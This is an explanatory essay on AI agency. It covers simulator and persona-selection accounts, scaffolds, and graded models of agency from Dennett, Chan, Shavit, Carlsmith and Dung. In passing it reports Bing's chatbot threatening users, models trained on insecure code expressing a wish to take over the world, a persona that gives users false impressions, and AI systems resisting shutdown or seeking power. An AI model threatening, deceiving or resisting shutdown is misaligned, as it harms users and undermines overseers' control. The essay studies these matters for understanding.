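# Agentic and non-agentic AI: what it means for a model to be slightly agentic, and whether agency grows with capability

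## What makes an AI system an agent

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses actions because of their expected results. Writers on AI mostly treat agency as a matter of degree, so one system can be more agentic than another. Researchers have used the word "agent" for decades, but it reached the general public when technology companies began building agents from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The companies offered these agents as assistants that book travel, write software or answer customers with little supervision. It is harder to tell how far such a system pursues goals than companies suggest in their advertising, partly because the same model can be used in very different products.

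### One model in four uses

Suppose that a traveller in Leeds wants to get to Lisbon in June and has a large language model to help her.

Developers first train every such model to predict the next word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to each possible next piece (a word or part of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the piece that actually came next would have received a slightly higher probability. This training takes weeks or months and uses billions or trillions of examples, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by more than a hundred experts. The result is a base model, which is a language model trained only to predict text.

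A program generates text from a base model by drawing one piece from the model's probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again on the longer text. If the traveller types "The cheapest way from Leeds to Lisbon in June is", the text may continue with the name of an airline, a complaint about airport parking, or the next four posts of an imaginary travel forum. All of these follow such words on the web, and the training did not favour continuations that would help someone get to Lisbon.

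The base model does contain a lot of information about plans and consequences, though. In an interview replayed in *AGI disagreements and misconceptions* (Wiblin and Rodriguez, 2025), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argued that a model has the material for acting before anyone asks it to act. Her reasoning is that the web is full of stories in which characters' actions have consequences, and a model can't predict the next word well without grasping how those consequences follow.

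Developers turn a base model into a chatbot by post-training, which covers all training after text prediction. Much of it is reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward may come from people's approval of an answer or from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or code runs. Now the traveller can ask how to get to Lisbon, and the model compares two routes and recommends one, but the traveller still has to judge the advice and buy the ticket. Rob Wiblin, one of the podcast's hosts, described this limit in 2023, saying that ChatGPT will draft an email, but the user has to work out what to do with the draft, and the same thing happens at every further step.

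Post-training selected a chatbot's answers by their results, strengthening the ones that earned approval or passed a check. This doesn't show that the chatbot is already an agent, because the finished model may not choose its words for their effects when it answers. It may only have acquired a habit of giving the kind of answer people like.

In the third use, the model works until a task is done. This requires a scaffold, a program around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. The scaffold sends the model a description of the goal ("book a flight to Lisbon for under £150"), a list of commands it may issue, and a record of the run so far. The model returns text, which can include a command such as a web search. The scaffold runs the command, adds the result to the record and sends the longer record back. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the task is finished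 or the run hits a limit. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of test results from a non-profit that measures AI abilities, describes runs of this kind, each with many steps and caps on time and the amount of text.

The loop adds feedback. Suppose the best flight has no seats left. A chatbot without tools would have no way to detect this. In the loop, the failed booking returns to the model as text, and the next output can be a search for another airline. Scientific American's *AI Agents with More Autonomy Than Chatbots Are Coming* uses the same example and quotes Silvio Savarese, chief scientist for AI research at the software company Salesforce, who considers the ability to adapt and react to an environment essential for an agent.

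A program that only answers questions, perfectly and without preferences, pursues no goal on its own. It can still be part of a system that pursues one, if other software repeatedly asks it which command would best serve the goal, carries out the answer and reports what happened. So it matters whether a claim about agency refers to a model or to the system around it. Bengio and colleagues give the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. The distinction isn't perfectly clean in practice, because developers also train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check. Some of the skill at carrying a task through is therefore in the model, and some is in the software around it.

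A loop with tools doesn't guarantee much agency either. The LessWrong post *the word agent is ambiguous* calls systems that have a set of tools and a task "taskbots". According to the post, most companies mean taskbots when they talk about "agentic AI", though the model in them often has hardly any agency, and well-written ordinary code could often do the job. The system's agency depends on how many choices the scaffold leaves open. If the scaffold fixes the steps in advance (search, sort by price, buy the first result), the model only fills in the details.

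Autonomy is distinct from agency and describes how far a system acts without human instruction or approval at each step. The scaffold may run every command immediately, or it may stop before payment and wait for the traveller to click "yes". A programmer can switch between the two with a line of code, without changing the model, the goal or the tools. Published definitions of an agent often include autonomy. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, defines agentic systems by the pursuit of complex goals "with limited direct supervision", and Bengio and colleagues include "little to no human oversight" in their definition. Antonio Gulli of Google, quoted in Language Log's *What makes an AI system an agent?*, leaves supervision out. He defines an agent as a system that perceives its environment and takes actions to achieve a specific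 goal, and says that planning and tools raise it above a plain language model. Gulli's definition is clearer, because under the other two, adding a confirmation button would make a booking system less of an agent even if it chose its actions exactly as before.

In the fourth use, the traveller types "look after my travel this year" and goes back to her own work. The scaffold now keeps notes between sessions and gives the model the relevant ones. Scientific American describes a similar personal agent, which would book a summer holiday while remembering a preference for window seats and a peanut allergy. The goal outlasts any single conversation, and the traveller no longer names each task. When the airline cancels a flight in October, the system has to infer from her original instruction that she needs another flight.

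The memory is stored outside the model. Each time the scaffold calls the model, the model has only its training and the record it is given. An assignment saved in a file can last for months, but it is lost if the file is lost. *Position: Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* (2025) argues that language-model agents remain stateless whatever memory and tools a scaffold adds, and so questions whether they have the continuity and consistency that people expect of an agent.

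Across the four uses, the person moves further from the action, which weakens oversight, people's ability to see what a system is doing, judge it, and correct or stop it. Someone reading a chatbot's answers keeps most of this ability, because she buys the ticket herself. When the system works in a loop, it may buy the ticket before she looks, leaving her only a record to read afterwards. With a standing assignment, that record may run to hundreds of pages, and she has probably stopped reading it. Bengio and colleagues see a heightened risk from agents because people have less chance to step in before even an ordinary error does harm.

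### Skill, goal pursuit and reach

A chess engine contrasts with the traveller's model. A typical engine tries out legal moves, the opponent's replies, and so on, many moves deep. It scores the final positions and works backwards to choose the move that leaves it best off if the opponent replies as well as possible. The top engines beat every human player. If an agent is a system that selects actions because of their expected results, a chess engine is a clearer example than any chatbot, because its search is designed to find out what each move leads to.

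Goal-directedness is the tendency to use available abilities and resources towards a goal. It is one component of agency, and a chess engine has it in an extreme form, because all its computing time goes into finding the winning move. A distracted grandmaster, by contrast, has the skill to win but uses only part of it. Despite the engine's skill and goal-directedness, nobody worries about losing control of it, because its calculations cover only squares, pieces and legal moves, and not the possibility of being switched off. Bengio and colleagues give chess as an example of narrow AI, their term for systems that perform one specific task or a few very similar ones.

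Skill, goal pursuit and reach can also vary separately in other ways. The program that executes a bank's standing orders has a lot of reach, because it can move large sums every month, but it has almost no skill and does no search. A base model has learned something about nearly everything, but it has no reach and was not trained to steer towards anything beyond the next word.

Developers can add what a language model lacks as an agent unusually easily. A scaffold can roughly turn one into a travel agent by connecting it to a web browser, which wouldn't work for a chess engine, because the language model's skill is already general. Its reach then depends on which tools and passwords people give it. Goal-directedness is much harder to judge. When a company calls its new model "more agentic", it may mean that the model is better at tasks, that it keeps working at them for longer, or only that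 the product comes with more tools.

### Tool or actor

In the August 2023 part of Wiblin and Rodriguez's episode, Wiblin considered who was worried about AI and who was not, and argued that whether someone sees AI systems as agents "explains so much of the variance in people's attitudes". Someone who sees AI as software, like autocorrect or Microsoft Word, will worry that it works badly or that terrorists will use it, as they use phones, but will find most of the alarm overblown. In Wiblin's experience, economists often think this way, treating AI as one more machine to put in a factory, and he added that he probably wouldn't be too worried either if he used their framework. Someone who sees AI systems as new beings with their own goals will think their arrival is momentous, whether it turns out well or badly.

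Wiblin agreed with the sceptics that ChatGPT was not then an agent in the way that a person is, but he did not think it followed that nobody need plan for machines that are. He thought people would very likely build them, because an assistant that can take a high-level goal and come back with the result is worth far more than one that drafts a single email.

This is Wiblin's impression after a summer of reading and talking to researchers, and he cited no survey for it. The diagnosis is still plausible, since two people can agree on everything a chatbot does today and disagree completely about what it is an early version of. The two labels are the weak part, because the same model can fit either one. The traveller's model is a tool when it recommends a flight and closer to an actor when it runs her bookings for a year, and most of that difference comes from the scaffold.

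The computer scientist Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, told Scientific American that AI researchers have viewed all their systems as agents for decades: "It's just that some of them are very simple." By that usage, chess engines and chatbots are agents, and presumably spam filters are too. Calling a system an agent therefore doesn't help separate tools from actors or assess risk. It is more useful to ask how agentic a system is and in which respects, and researchers have proposed several accounts of what degrees of agency measure.

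"Very slightly agentic" was a fair description of the chatbots of 2023. They answered when asked, remembered little or nothing between conversations, and left nearly every action to the user. Companies have since moved toward selling agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page of the online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects examples from 2025. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, wrote that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft devoted its developer conference to the "age of AI agents".

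By late 2026, companies sell the strongest models as agents and people use them that way. These models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could succeed about half the time at software tasks that take a person roughly 12 working hours, though the estimate had a wide margin of error. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that models' abilities were still rising fast and becoming harder to measure.

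Such figures measure skill. METR warns that its numbers describe how difficult a task is, not how long a system can act on its own. A model that completes a day's work has kept to a goal that a person set, while a scaffold prompted it to take each turn. Whether "very slightly agentic" still describes such a model depends on how much of the persistence comes from the model rather than from the scaffold and the person who set the task.

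## How a language model differs from a goal-directed agent

The system that books the traveller's flight to Lisbon behaves as though some part of it had the goal of getting a ticket. That goal could be in the network (the trained model itself), in the character the network writes lines for (the helpful assistant that calls itself "I"), or in the scaffold, where the traveller's instruction is stored as a line of text. The location matters for predicting what the system will do after someone edits that line, because the edit would remove a goal in the scaffold but not one in the network.

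### A network that writes characters

In September 2022, the pseudonymous researcher janus published *Simulators*, an essay on what kind of thing a base model is. GPT-3, the text predictor OpenAI released in 2020, fit poorly with most theory about dangerous AI, which had assumed an agent. Janus quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who saw no sign that GPT-3 had goals beyond completing text and thought it was "more like a chameleon that can take the shape of many different agents".

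Janus argues that because people with goals wrote the training text, a network that predicts it well must predict what such people would write next. Janus compares the network to a law of physics, which governs both a person crossing a street and a rock rolling downhill but has no goals itself. Janus calls the network a "simulator" and the people and things in its text "simulacra", and attributes any goals to the simulacra rather than the simulator.

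One of the essay's examples is a prompt about a desperate smuggler who must get radioactive material across several borders. The model works out whom to contact, how to pay the first bribe and how to get a visa. This is planning, at least in the text. But if the next paragraph follows a border guard, the same model will plan for the guard. It may also put obstacles in the smuggler's way, such as an arrest, because stories often include them. An agent that wanted the cargo delivered would have no reason to do this.

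Janus generalises this as the "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goal and any level of skill, up to the limit of the model's own ability. A better predictor is also better at simulating unskilled agents. If the thesis is right, greater capability doesn't by itself make a base model more agentic, although it does let the model simulate more capable agents.

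The simulator account implies that a model's goals should change as soon as the text changes, and no preference should persist when the character changes. A base model that steered stories of every kind towards the same outcome would count against it. The account also implies that the network should do nothing to keep a scene going or to control what text it receives next. Janus argues that a base model never generates text during training, so training can't reward it for influencing its own input. This argument doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which the model does generate text.

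Janus did not present the account as reassuring. The essay takes up a point from another writer, Veedrac, that a model's actions can be those of an agent that kills you even if the model doesn't care about their consequences. If a model simulates a smuggler who orders a bribe, and a scaffold carries out the order, someone receives a real bribe.

### One character, made steady

The first assistants that developers made from base models were erratic. Will Petillo, introducing an interview about simulator theory, recalls Microsoft's Bing chatbot of February 2023, which threatened one user and told another that it had spied on its developers through their webcams. Such outbursts are strange for a question-answering machine, but less so if the network was simulating a character and the conversation had drifted into a story where that character would behave this way.

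In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic argue that a network learns to simulate many characters as it learns to predict text, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They acknowledge that the idea is not new. They illustrate the first step with a story completed by a base model, in which Linda asks her former colleague David for a job reference. David secretly wants the same job and gives her a lukewarm reference. To write this, the network has to keep track of what David wants. Even someone who doubts that the network wants anything can sensibly say that David wants the job. Marks and colleagues propose to talk about the Assistant's goals in the same way.

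One can also predict the effects of training by asking, for each training example, what sort of character would give that answer to that request. Training on the example should make the Assistant more like that character.

The rule accounts for a result that had surprised researchers. They trained a model to write insecure code in reply to simple programming requests, and it began to express a desire to harm humans or take over the world, though the code mentioned neither. A person who secretly puts security holes into someone else's program is probably malicious, and malicious characters say such things. If the request openly asks for insecure code, writing it is only obedience, so by the rule the model should not become malicious in other contexts. Researchers also trained a model on the same code with requests changed in this way, and it did not become broadly malicious.

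The character account explains the two results together better than the simpler explanation of the second, that the model learned to write bad code when asked. The simpler explanation doesn't account for why the first model started talking about taking over the world. Marks and colleagues also cite work on the internals of GPT-4o, in which one pattern of internal activity strongly controlled the malicious behaviour. The same pattern was active when the model processed quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. This malicious character may be fairly stable. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on which part of such a system could be a mind, points out that it recurs without anyone prompting for it.

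*Whether, Not Which* (2026), a study of how models represent emotion, found that simple classifiers could detect emotion in the internal activity of both base models and versions trained to follow instructions. This is weaker evidence for the claim that post-training selects from what is already in the base model, because the result also fits most other accounts.

Behaviour that no plausible character would show would count against persona selection, and models sometimes seem to behave this way. They have stated, for example, that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. When someone asked Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 whether 3 + 5 = 8, it worked out that this was correct, answered "No", and then apologised and reversed itself. Marks and colleagues argue that the model is still playing a character in such cases, but playing it badly, much as an author who doesn't know the boiling point of water will write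 a scientist who gets it wrong. That may well be true of arithmetic slips. But if human-like behaviour confirms the account and any other behaviour is put down to a poor performance, little could refute it. A harder test would be whether a model ever pursues an aim that no character in its training text would have, and keeps pursuing it when it switches to a different character.

### Whether anything stands behind the character

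Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant is the only source of agency in the system, and they describe a range of views. At one end is the "shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, which holds that the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only to achieve them. If so, knowing the Assistant's character is not enough to predict what the system will do. At the other end is the view that the network runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program, without any goals of its own.

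An intermediate view, perhaps easier to believe, is that a network can behave as if it had a goal that none of its characters has. Suppose a developer trains a model to keep users talking. The network might learn to switch between characters until it finds one that holds the user's attention, even though no single character has the goal of keeping users talking. Marks and colleagues call this a "router". In their second example, a developer trains a model to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network could learn to simulate a well-informed character who lies, or to switch, for that one topic, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020. The user would get a false impression either way, although in the second case no character would have lied.

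There is some evidence against a strong shoggoth, a hidden agent within the model. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the prompt "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation. The model continued with what looks like the end of a programming file. They say that trained models typically behave much like base models outside conversations, with no sign of such an agent.

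An experiment with coin flips complicates the distinction. Researchers wrote a message in the user's voice saying that a coin flip would decide which of two tasks Claude Sonnet 4.5 would get. The model tends to prefer one of the tasks, such as working out a probability with dice, and strongly prefers to avoid the other, such as writing a program to poison a city's water supply. The message broke off just before the result of the flip, and the model had to continue it. When heads meant the dice task, it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. It also favoured the preferred task across 50 versions that varied the tasks and swapped heads and tails. Its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

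Janus's account predicts the base model's even split. The trained model favored one outcome even when writing the user's words, which shows that post-training affected more than the Assistant's own lines. The trained model is therefore no longer a pure predictor, though favoring an outcome in a sentence about a coin falls far short of planning. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't distinguish between the remaining explanations. The network may have taken on the Assistant's preferences, or the Assistant's traits may simply carry over into everything the network writes.

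*The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that post-trained models, unlike base models, can recognise when they are producing text themselves. It concludes that if a post-trained model has a self at all, that self is the Assistant character.

Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse characters because that is the easiest way to get a model to behave like a helpful person. They admit that agency can also arise without characters. For example, networks have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning from a random start, with no human games to imitate. The more reinforcement learning developers add to language models, the more room there is for agency of that kind. Post-training grew a lot during 2025. Marks and colleagues' impression is that their account predicted behaviour no worse by the end of that year, but they present no measurement.

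### The scaffold and the goal it holds

The third candidate, the scaffold (or "harness"), is the easiest to inspect. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of AI agents, treats it as one cause of an agent's behaviour. The survey cites SWE-agent, a scaffold for repairing software, whose designers argued that the choice of commands and feedback materially affects what a model does. A test score therefore depends on the scaffold as well as the model.

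In the traveller's case, the goal is written in the scaffold. If she changes "Lisbon" to "Porto", the system will search for flights to Porto with the same persistence, even though the network has not changed.

Xing, Deng and Hou (2026), in *Critique of Agent Model*, use this to distinguish two kinds of system. They call a system "agentic" if its competence comes from workflows that engineers have built around a model, and "agentive" if its goals, identity, decision-making, self-regulation and learning arise within it. They think only agentive systems have genuine agency, and they class today's coding agents and "AI co-scientists" as agentic. In a passage that Downes (2026) quotes, they say that a full agent keeps updating its own parameters from what happens to it in use. The travel system's notes between sessions would not qualify, because they don't change the network.

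The line between model and scaffold is useful, but it moves because training on completed tasks shifts some of the scaffold's work into the network. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a study of how much scaffolds contribute, cites earlier experiments on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments. In those experiments, a stronger model or more reasoning often made a bigger difference than the choice of scaffold variant. This is consistent with stronger models developing procedures that developers used to write for them, although every variant kept some scaffolding made for those environments. Deng recommends moving in this direction in a note posted with *Critique of Agent Model*, writing that better agents come from "models that can harness themselves".

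Xing and colleagues also conflate planning and self-correction with choosing a goal. A system could do all its own planning and self-correction and still take its goal from a line that a person typed. By their standard it would not be fully agentic, but it would pursue whatever goal it was given very effectively.

### A technology made of other people's writing

Some social scientists think that looking for a goal inside a language model rests on a mistaken idea of what the model is. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans call talk of large models as intelligent agents "fundamentally misconceived". The models let people use information that other people have accumulated, and Farrell and colleagues argue that the right comparisons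 are with writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracies. In a later paper, *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to think of the models as "self-motivated agents in the making".

This could sound out of date now. The philosopher Tom Cochrane writes in Information Age's *Do AI agents have minds?* (2026) that AI agents have hacked technology start-ups and solved some of the world's most famous open mathematical questions. Farrell's *Agentic AI is myth set in motion* (2026) summarises an essay on agents that Farrell and Shalizi wrote for the *Economist* in October 2026. The essay compares AI to the Homeric songs that inspired Alexander the Great's conquests. Singers of oral epics learned stock situations, names and phrases and composed a new version from them each time, rather than memorising thousands of lines. On this view, a language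 model has extracted such structures from nearly everything people have written down. With a harness around it, the model can combine known mathematical ideas and check whether the result passes Lean, a program that verifies proofs. It can combine ways of breaking into a computer by the same method.

Farrell credits work by Murray Shanahan and colleagues that describes language models as role play, so Farrell's cultural account is closer to janus's than it looks. Both accounts attribute goals to the text rather than to the network. The cultural account would be hard to defend if models showed aims that neither the written record nor their instructions could explain.

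It has less bearing on whether the whole system is goal-directed. A system that tries one combination after another, keeps what works and stops when the proof is complete is working towards a result, wherever its materials came from. The comparison with bureaucracies even supports this, since a tax office is not an individual mind, yet it pursues unpaid tax for years, through changes of staff, and is hard to stop.

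### Purposes from outside

The philosopher Nicholas Shea grants AI agents more than Farrell and colleagues do. In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, published in *Mind & Language* in November 2026, Shea argues that AI agents have purposes, unlike rocks and glaciers. But these purposes are "externally-imposed", whereas living things have purposes of their own. Shea does not think that having one's own purposes requires organic material. AI systems could come to have them, and Shea already sees tiny hints of this, but developers could also choose to keep building tools.

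Cochrane makes a similar but sharper distinction. A thermostat regulates the temperature without having the goal of regulating it. An AI agent may come up with unexpected sub-goals, but these are meaningless apart from the aims people set, just as running past a defender means nothing outside a game of football. Cochrane thinks living things can generate goals because their mental activity arises from keeping themselves alive.

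If Shea and Cochrane are right, does getting its goal from others change what a system will do, or only what people should call it?

Where a goal came from seems to make no difference to how hard a system pursues it. Programmers gave the chess engine its goal, and it plays no worse for that. It chooses moves by comparing options against the goal, and this procedure works the same way whatever the goal's source. Similarly, many people work harder at an employer's targets than at anything they chose for themselves. Cochrane may be right that a sub-goal such as getting past a defender has no meaning without the game, but players still achieve it.

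A purpose can be imposed on an AI system without anyone intending it. Shea holds that current AI systems lack purposes of their own even when they pursue goals that conflict with what people want. The model trained on insecure code became malicious because of its trainers' examples, though nobody had asked for malice. So the claim that AI has only imposed purposes doesn't imply that AI will do what people want.

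The label "agent" matters for law and ethics. *The Phantom Agent*, a legal article from Stanford, treats AI systems as "non-personal agents" and attributes their conduct to identifiable people or companies under existing doctrines. In *To Make AI Rules, Policymakers Must Resist the Influence of ‘Radical Intentionalists’*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) criticizes the industry for reading intentions into whatever its models do and urges policymakers not to do the same. One can take that advice and still ask whether a system steers towards a result, because that depends on what happens when something gets in its way.

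In another piece, *Representation and Agency* (2026), Shea proposes a measure that bears more directly on behaviour. On this measure, systems become more agentive as they get better at keeping their representations consistent and their behaviour unified in purpose. A base model that plans for the smuggler and then for the guard has almost no such unity. Post-training that makes the model keep to one character gives it some, even though every trait of that character came from outside.

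Where a goal comes from probably matters most when there is no task. An animal looks after itself whether or not anyone has given it something to do. A system whose only goals were given to it has no standing reason to keep running. It might still resist a shutdown halfway through a job, because it can't finish the job once it is off, but that resistance should end when the job does. It might also resist because it learned its character from writing by people, most of whom want to go on living, and that resistance could appear even in idle conversation.

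## Accounts of agency as a matter of degree

Calling a system "slightly agentic" assumes that agency comes in degrees, and researchers disagree about what the degrees measure. Some ask how well people can predict a system's behaviour by assuming it has goals. Others divide agency into components, such as planning and freedom from supervision, and rate a system on each.

### Prediction from beliefs and desires

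In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) describes three ways a player might try to predict a chess computer's next move. Taking the physical stance, she would trace the electrical currents through the machine. This is possible in principle but hopeless in practice, and people mostly take the physical stance when a machine isn't working, for example because it isn't plugged in. Taking the design stance, she would work through the program's instructions and assume that each part does its job. People use this stance to predict that a typewriter's bell will ring near the margin, but the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict this way. Her best option was the intentional stance, which means treating a system as if it had beliefs and desires and predicting that it will do what makes sense given both. In chess, she would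 work out the most rational move for a player who wants to win and knows the position.

On Dennett's account, a system is an agent to the extent that the intentional stance predicts its behavior well. He thought it didn't matter whether a computer really has beliefs, because the predictions are the same if we speak of stored information and goal specifications instead. The predictions also don't depend on what the machine is made of, where it came from or whether it is conscious.

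The stance also works on very simple things. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, describes a thermostat that closes a switch because it "perceives" that the room is below 65 degrees, "wants" it to be at 65 and "thinks" that closing the switch will warm it. This description isn't wrong, but anyone who knows how the switch works can make the same prediction without it. Bennett contrasts the thermostat with an animal that looks for food in many different ways, in response to many sights and smells. A description of its physiology probably wouldn't show what these behaviours have in common, whereas "it is looking for food" does. By this test, the stance is more useful for the system that books the traveller's flight than for the thermostat. When the system tries another airline, then another airport, then a train to London, its commands have little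 in common except that each might get her to Lisbon.

Dennett's account has a gap when applied to risk, because a record of good predictions covers situations people have already seen, while worries about AI usually concern situations nobody has seen. A chess player can predict an engine's moves in new positions because the engine runs the same search in all of them. A language model's past behaviour might fit a goal but come from a habit that fails in new surroundings, so trusting a prediction there requires knowing why earlier predictions worked. Other researchers have since given Dennett's idea a mathematical form, but most accounts of AI agency list components instead.

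### Four lists of components

Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) wrote *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* partly to counter the view that developers fully control what their systems do. They name four characteristics that increase agency, especially in combination, but decline to define agency itself. A system is more agentic the more it can achieve a goal without being told how (underspecification) and the more its actions affect the world with no human in between (directness of impact). It is also more agentic the more it acts as if built to achieve a particular measurable objective (goal-directedness), and the more its decisions depend on one another over time or its predictions reach into the distant future (long-term planning).

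Chan and colleagues give the example of a literature review. With a search engine, a person has to type the queries, pick the papers, read them and write the text. A more agentic system takes the topic and finds and compiles the papers itself, so the person no longer decides which ones matter. Many factory robots run for long periods without an operator, but Chan and colleagues don't count them as agents because they affect only the product in front of them. *The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of agent products, adopts the same four characteristics and uses directness to explain how the risks from agents differ from those of chatbots. Chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on what they write, for example by running malicious code, while an agent can break into a website itself.

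Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI use the word "agenticness" for how well a system can adapt in pursuing complex goals in complex environments with limited supervision. They measure it by the complexity of the goals, the complexity of the environment, adaptability to unexpected events, and independent execution. For example, a system that plays every board game expertly handles a more complex environment than one that plays only chess, and a human customer-service worker is more adaptable than a phone menu. Scaffolds can increase a system's agenticness without any change to the model. Web browsing helps with adaptability, and running code helps with independent execution.

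Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness is distinct from performance and generality. This distinction is hard to maintain because one part of their definition, goal complexity, includes how difficult the goal would be for a human and how wide a range of goals the system can achieve. By that measure, a more capable model is almost automatically more agentic, so the definition largely settles whether agency grows with capability before anyone looks at the evidence.

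Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, needed a definition for a narrower purpose, identifying systems that might seek power over people. Such a system engages in agentic planning, meaning that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. It also has strategic awareness, meaning that its model covers the effects of gaining or losing power. For example, it could predict the results of resisting a shutdown about as accurately as a person could, and would use that prediction in planning.

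Carlsmith counts AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, as an agentic planner, and excludes thermostats, forest fires and balls rolling downhill. Writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't make a system an agentic planner unless it chose its words to promote an objective. AlphaGo, a Go program, plans but lacks strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board. Carlsmith doesn't require a system to plan all the time, to have long-term goals or to have any particular opportunities to act, so a program that can only answer questions might count as an agentic planner. He also lists the lack of clarity in these concepts among the most likely ways for his whole argument to mislead.

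The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, gives the most detailed account, with five dimensions. The basic one is goal-directedness, and Dung argues that a system without any is not an agent. A system is minimally goal-directed if it seeks certain states in many situations and returns to them after a disturbance, so that ascribing goals to it helps to predict it. A pocket calculator doesn't qualify because it doesn't keep seeking any state. A system is highly goal-directed if it estimates the result of each possible action and how good that result would be, then picks the best action. By contrast, a system acting out of habit has learned that an action tends to be rewarded but does not represent the result. Experimenters can tell the two apart in animals by making a reward worthless. A rat that pressed a lever to get food then stops, while one that pressed it out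 of habit continues for a while.

Dung uses "autonomy", the second dimension, in an unusual sense. It covers whether a system starts its own activity and how much it relies on learning rather than on what its designer built in. The need for a person's help or approval falls under efficacy instead. A system has no efficacy if it only informs a human who then acts, a little if it acts under supervision, and a lot if it acts on the physical world with nobody assisting or monitoring. Planning is how far ahead a system can make decisions that depend on one another, and it counts only if the system learned to plan. The last dimension, acting for reasons, requires beliefs and the ability to reflect on one's reasons and endorse or reject them.

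All four accounts include goals and decisions that fit together over time. All but Carlsmith's also count how little people are involved. Chan and colleagues and Dung leave out how difficult a system's tasks are, and Carlsmith treats that as a separate condition. The most important omission is strategic awareness, which only Carlsmith includes. Two systems could run a warehouse equally well and score identically on Dung's five dimensions, but if one had no information about its own off switch, only the other could plan to avoid being switched off.

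### Five systems compared

The scores below are illustrative. They apply Dung's criteria loosely, from 0 (absent) to 3 (high), and a reader could defend different numbers in several cells. The last row is a coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI Codex. The programmer Simon Willison describes a coding agent as an agent that can write and execute code.

| System | Goal-directedness | Autonomy (Dung's sense) | Efficacy | Planning | Acting for reasons |
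|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | 1: brings the room back to one temperature | 1: runs unprompted but learns nothing | 3: switches the boiler with nobody's help | 0: reacts only to the current temperature | 0: has no beliefs to reflect on |
| Chess engine | 3: compares the results of possible moves | 0: waits for a position and doesn't learn during play | 1: acts only on a virtual board | 1: looks far ahead, but by a search that programmers wrote | 0: cannot reflect on why it prefers a move |
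| Base model | 1: keeps to likely text, whatever the subject | 0: produces nothing until a program runs it | 0: leaves its text for others to use | 0: writes plans for characters but follows none | 0: gives reasons only in a character's voice |
| Chat assistant without tools | 1: returns to helping when a user digresses, perhaps from habit | 0: waits for a message | 0: leaves every action to the user | 1: sets out long plans but carries through only its answers | 1: can revise its stated reasons, which may not be the real ones |
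| Coding agent, late 2026 | 2: tries other methods when one fails | 1: continues once someone starts it, and learns mainly through notes | 2: runs code and edits files, often under supervision | 2: completes work that would take a person a day or more | 1: can revise its stated reasons, with the same doubt |

Adding up the rows would be a mistake, because the thermostat and the chess engine both total 5 but have almost nothing in common. Dung says that one system has more agency than another overall only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. By this rule, the coding agent is more agentic than the chat assistant, and the chat assistant is more agentic than the base model. The coding agent and the chess engine can't be ranked overall, because the engine is more goal-directed and the coding agent scores higher on every other dimension.

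The rule also makes the thermostat more agentic than the base model, although the base model has learned far more, because Dung's dimensions don't count knowledge that a system doesn't use in pursuing a goal. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) has a similar result. It grades several systems on how they choose actions, represent the results and adapt, and it grades a robotic gripper above a language model for representing results. The gripper models how its force will move an object, whereas the language model, according to the paper, has only correlations between prompts and responses. That grade is for a model without tools, and it seems harsh for one that can plan a smuggler's route across several borders.

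The engine scores low on planning because Dung requires planning to be learned. This requirement makes sense if agency is meant to reflect flexibility. It matters less for risk, because a search that programmers wrote can pursue a goal as persistently as a learned one, although its makers probably have a better idea of what it will consider.

### What "very slightly agentic" can mean

The table makes it possible to separate four things that someone might mean by calling a system "very slightly agentic".

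People who call a system slightly agentic might mean that it is weak on every dimension. The chat assistant comes closest to this, scoring no higher than 1 on any of them. Such a system can still do harm by giving bad advice, but only if a person chooses to follow it. Simultaneous increases in several scores deserve attention, because Chan and colleagues expect the characteristics to matter most in combination, and a single product update can add tools, memory and longer runs.

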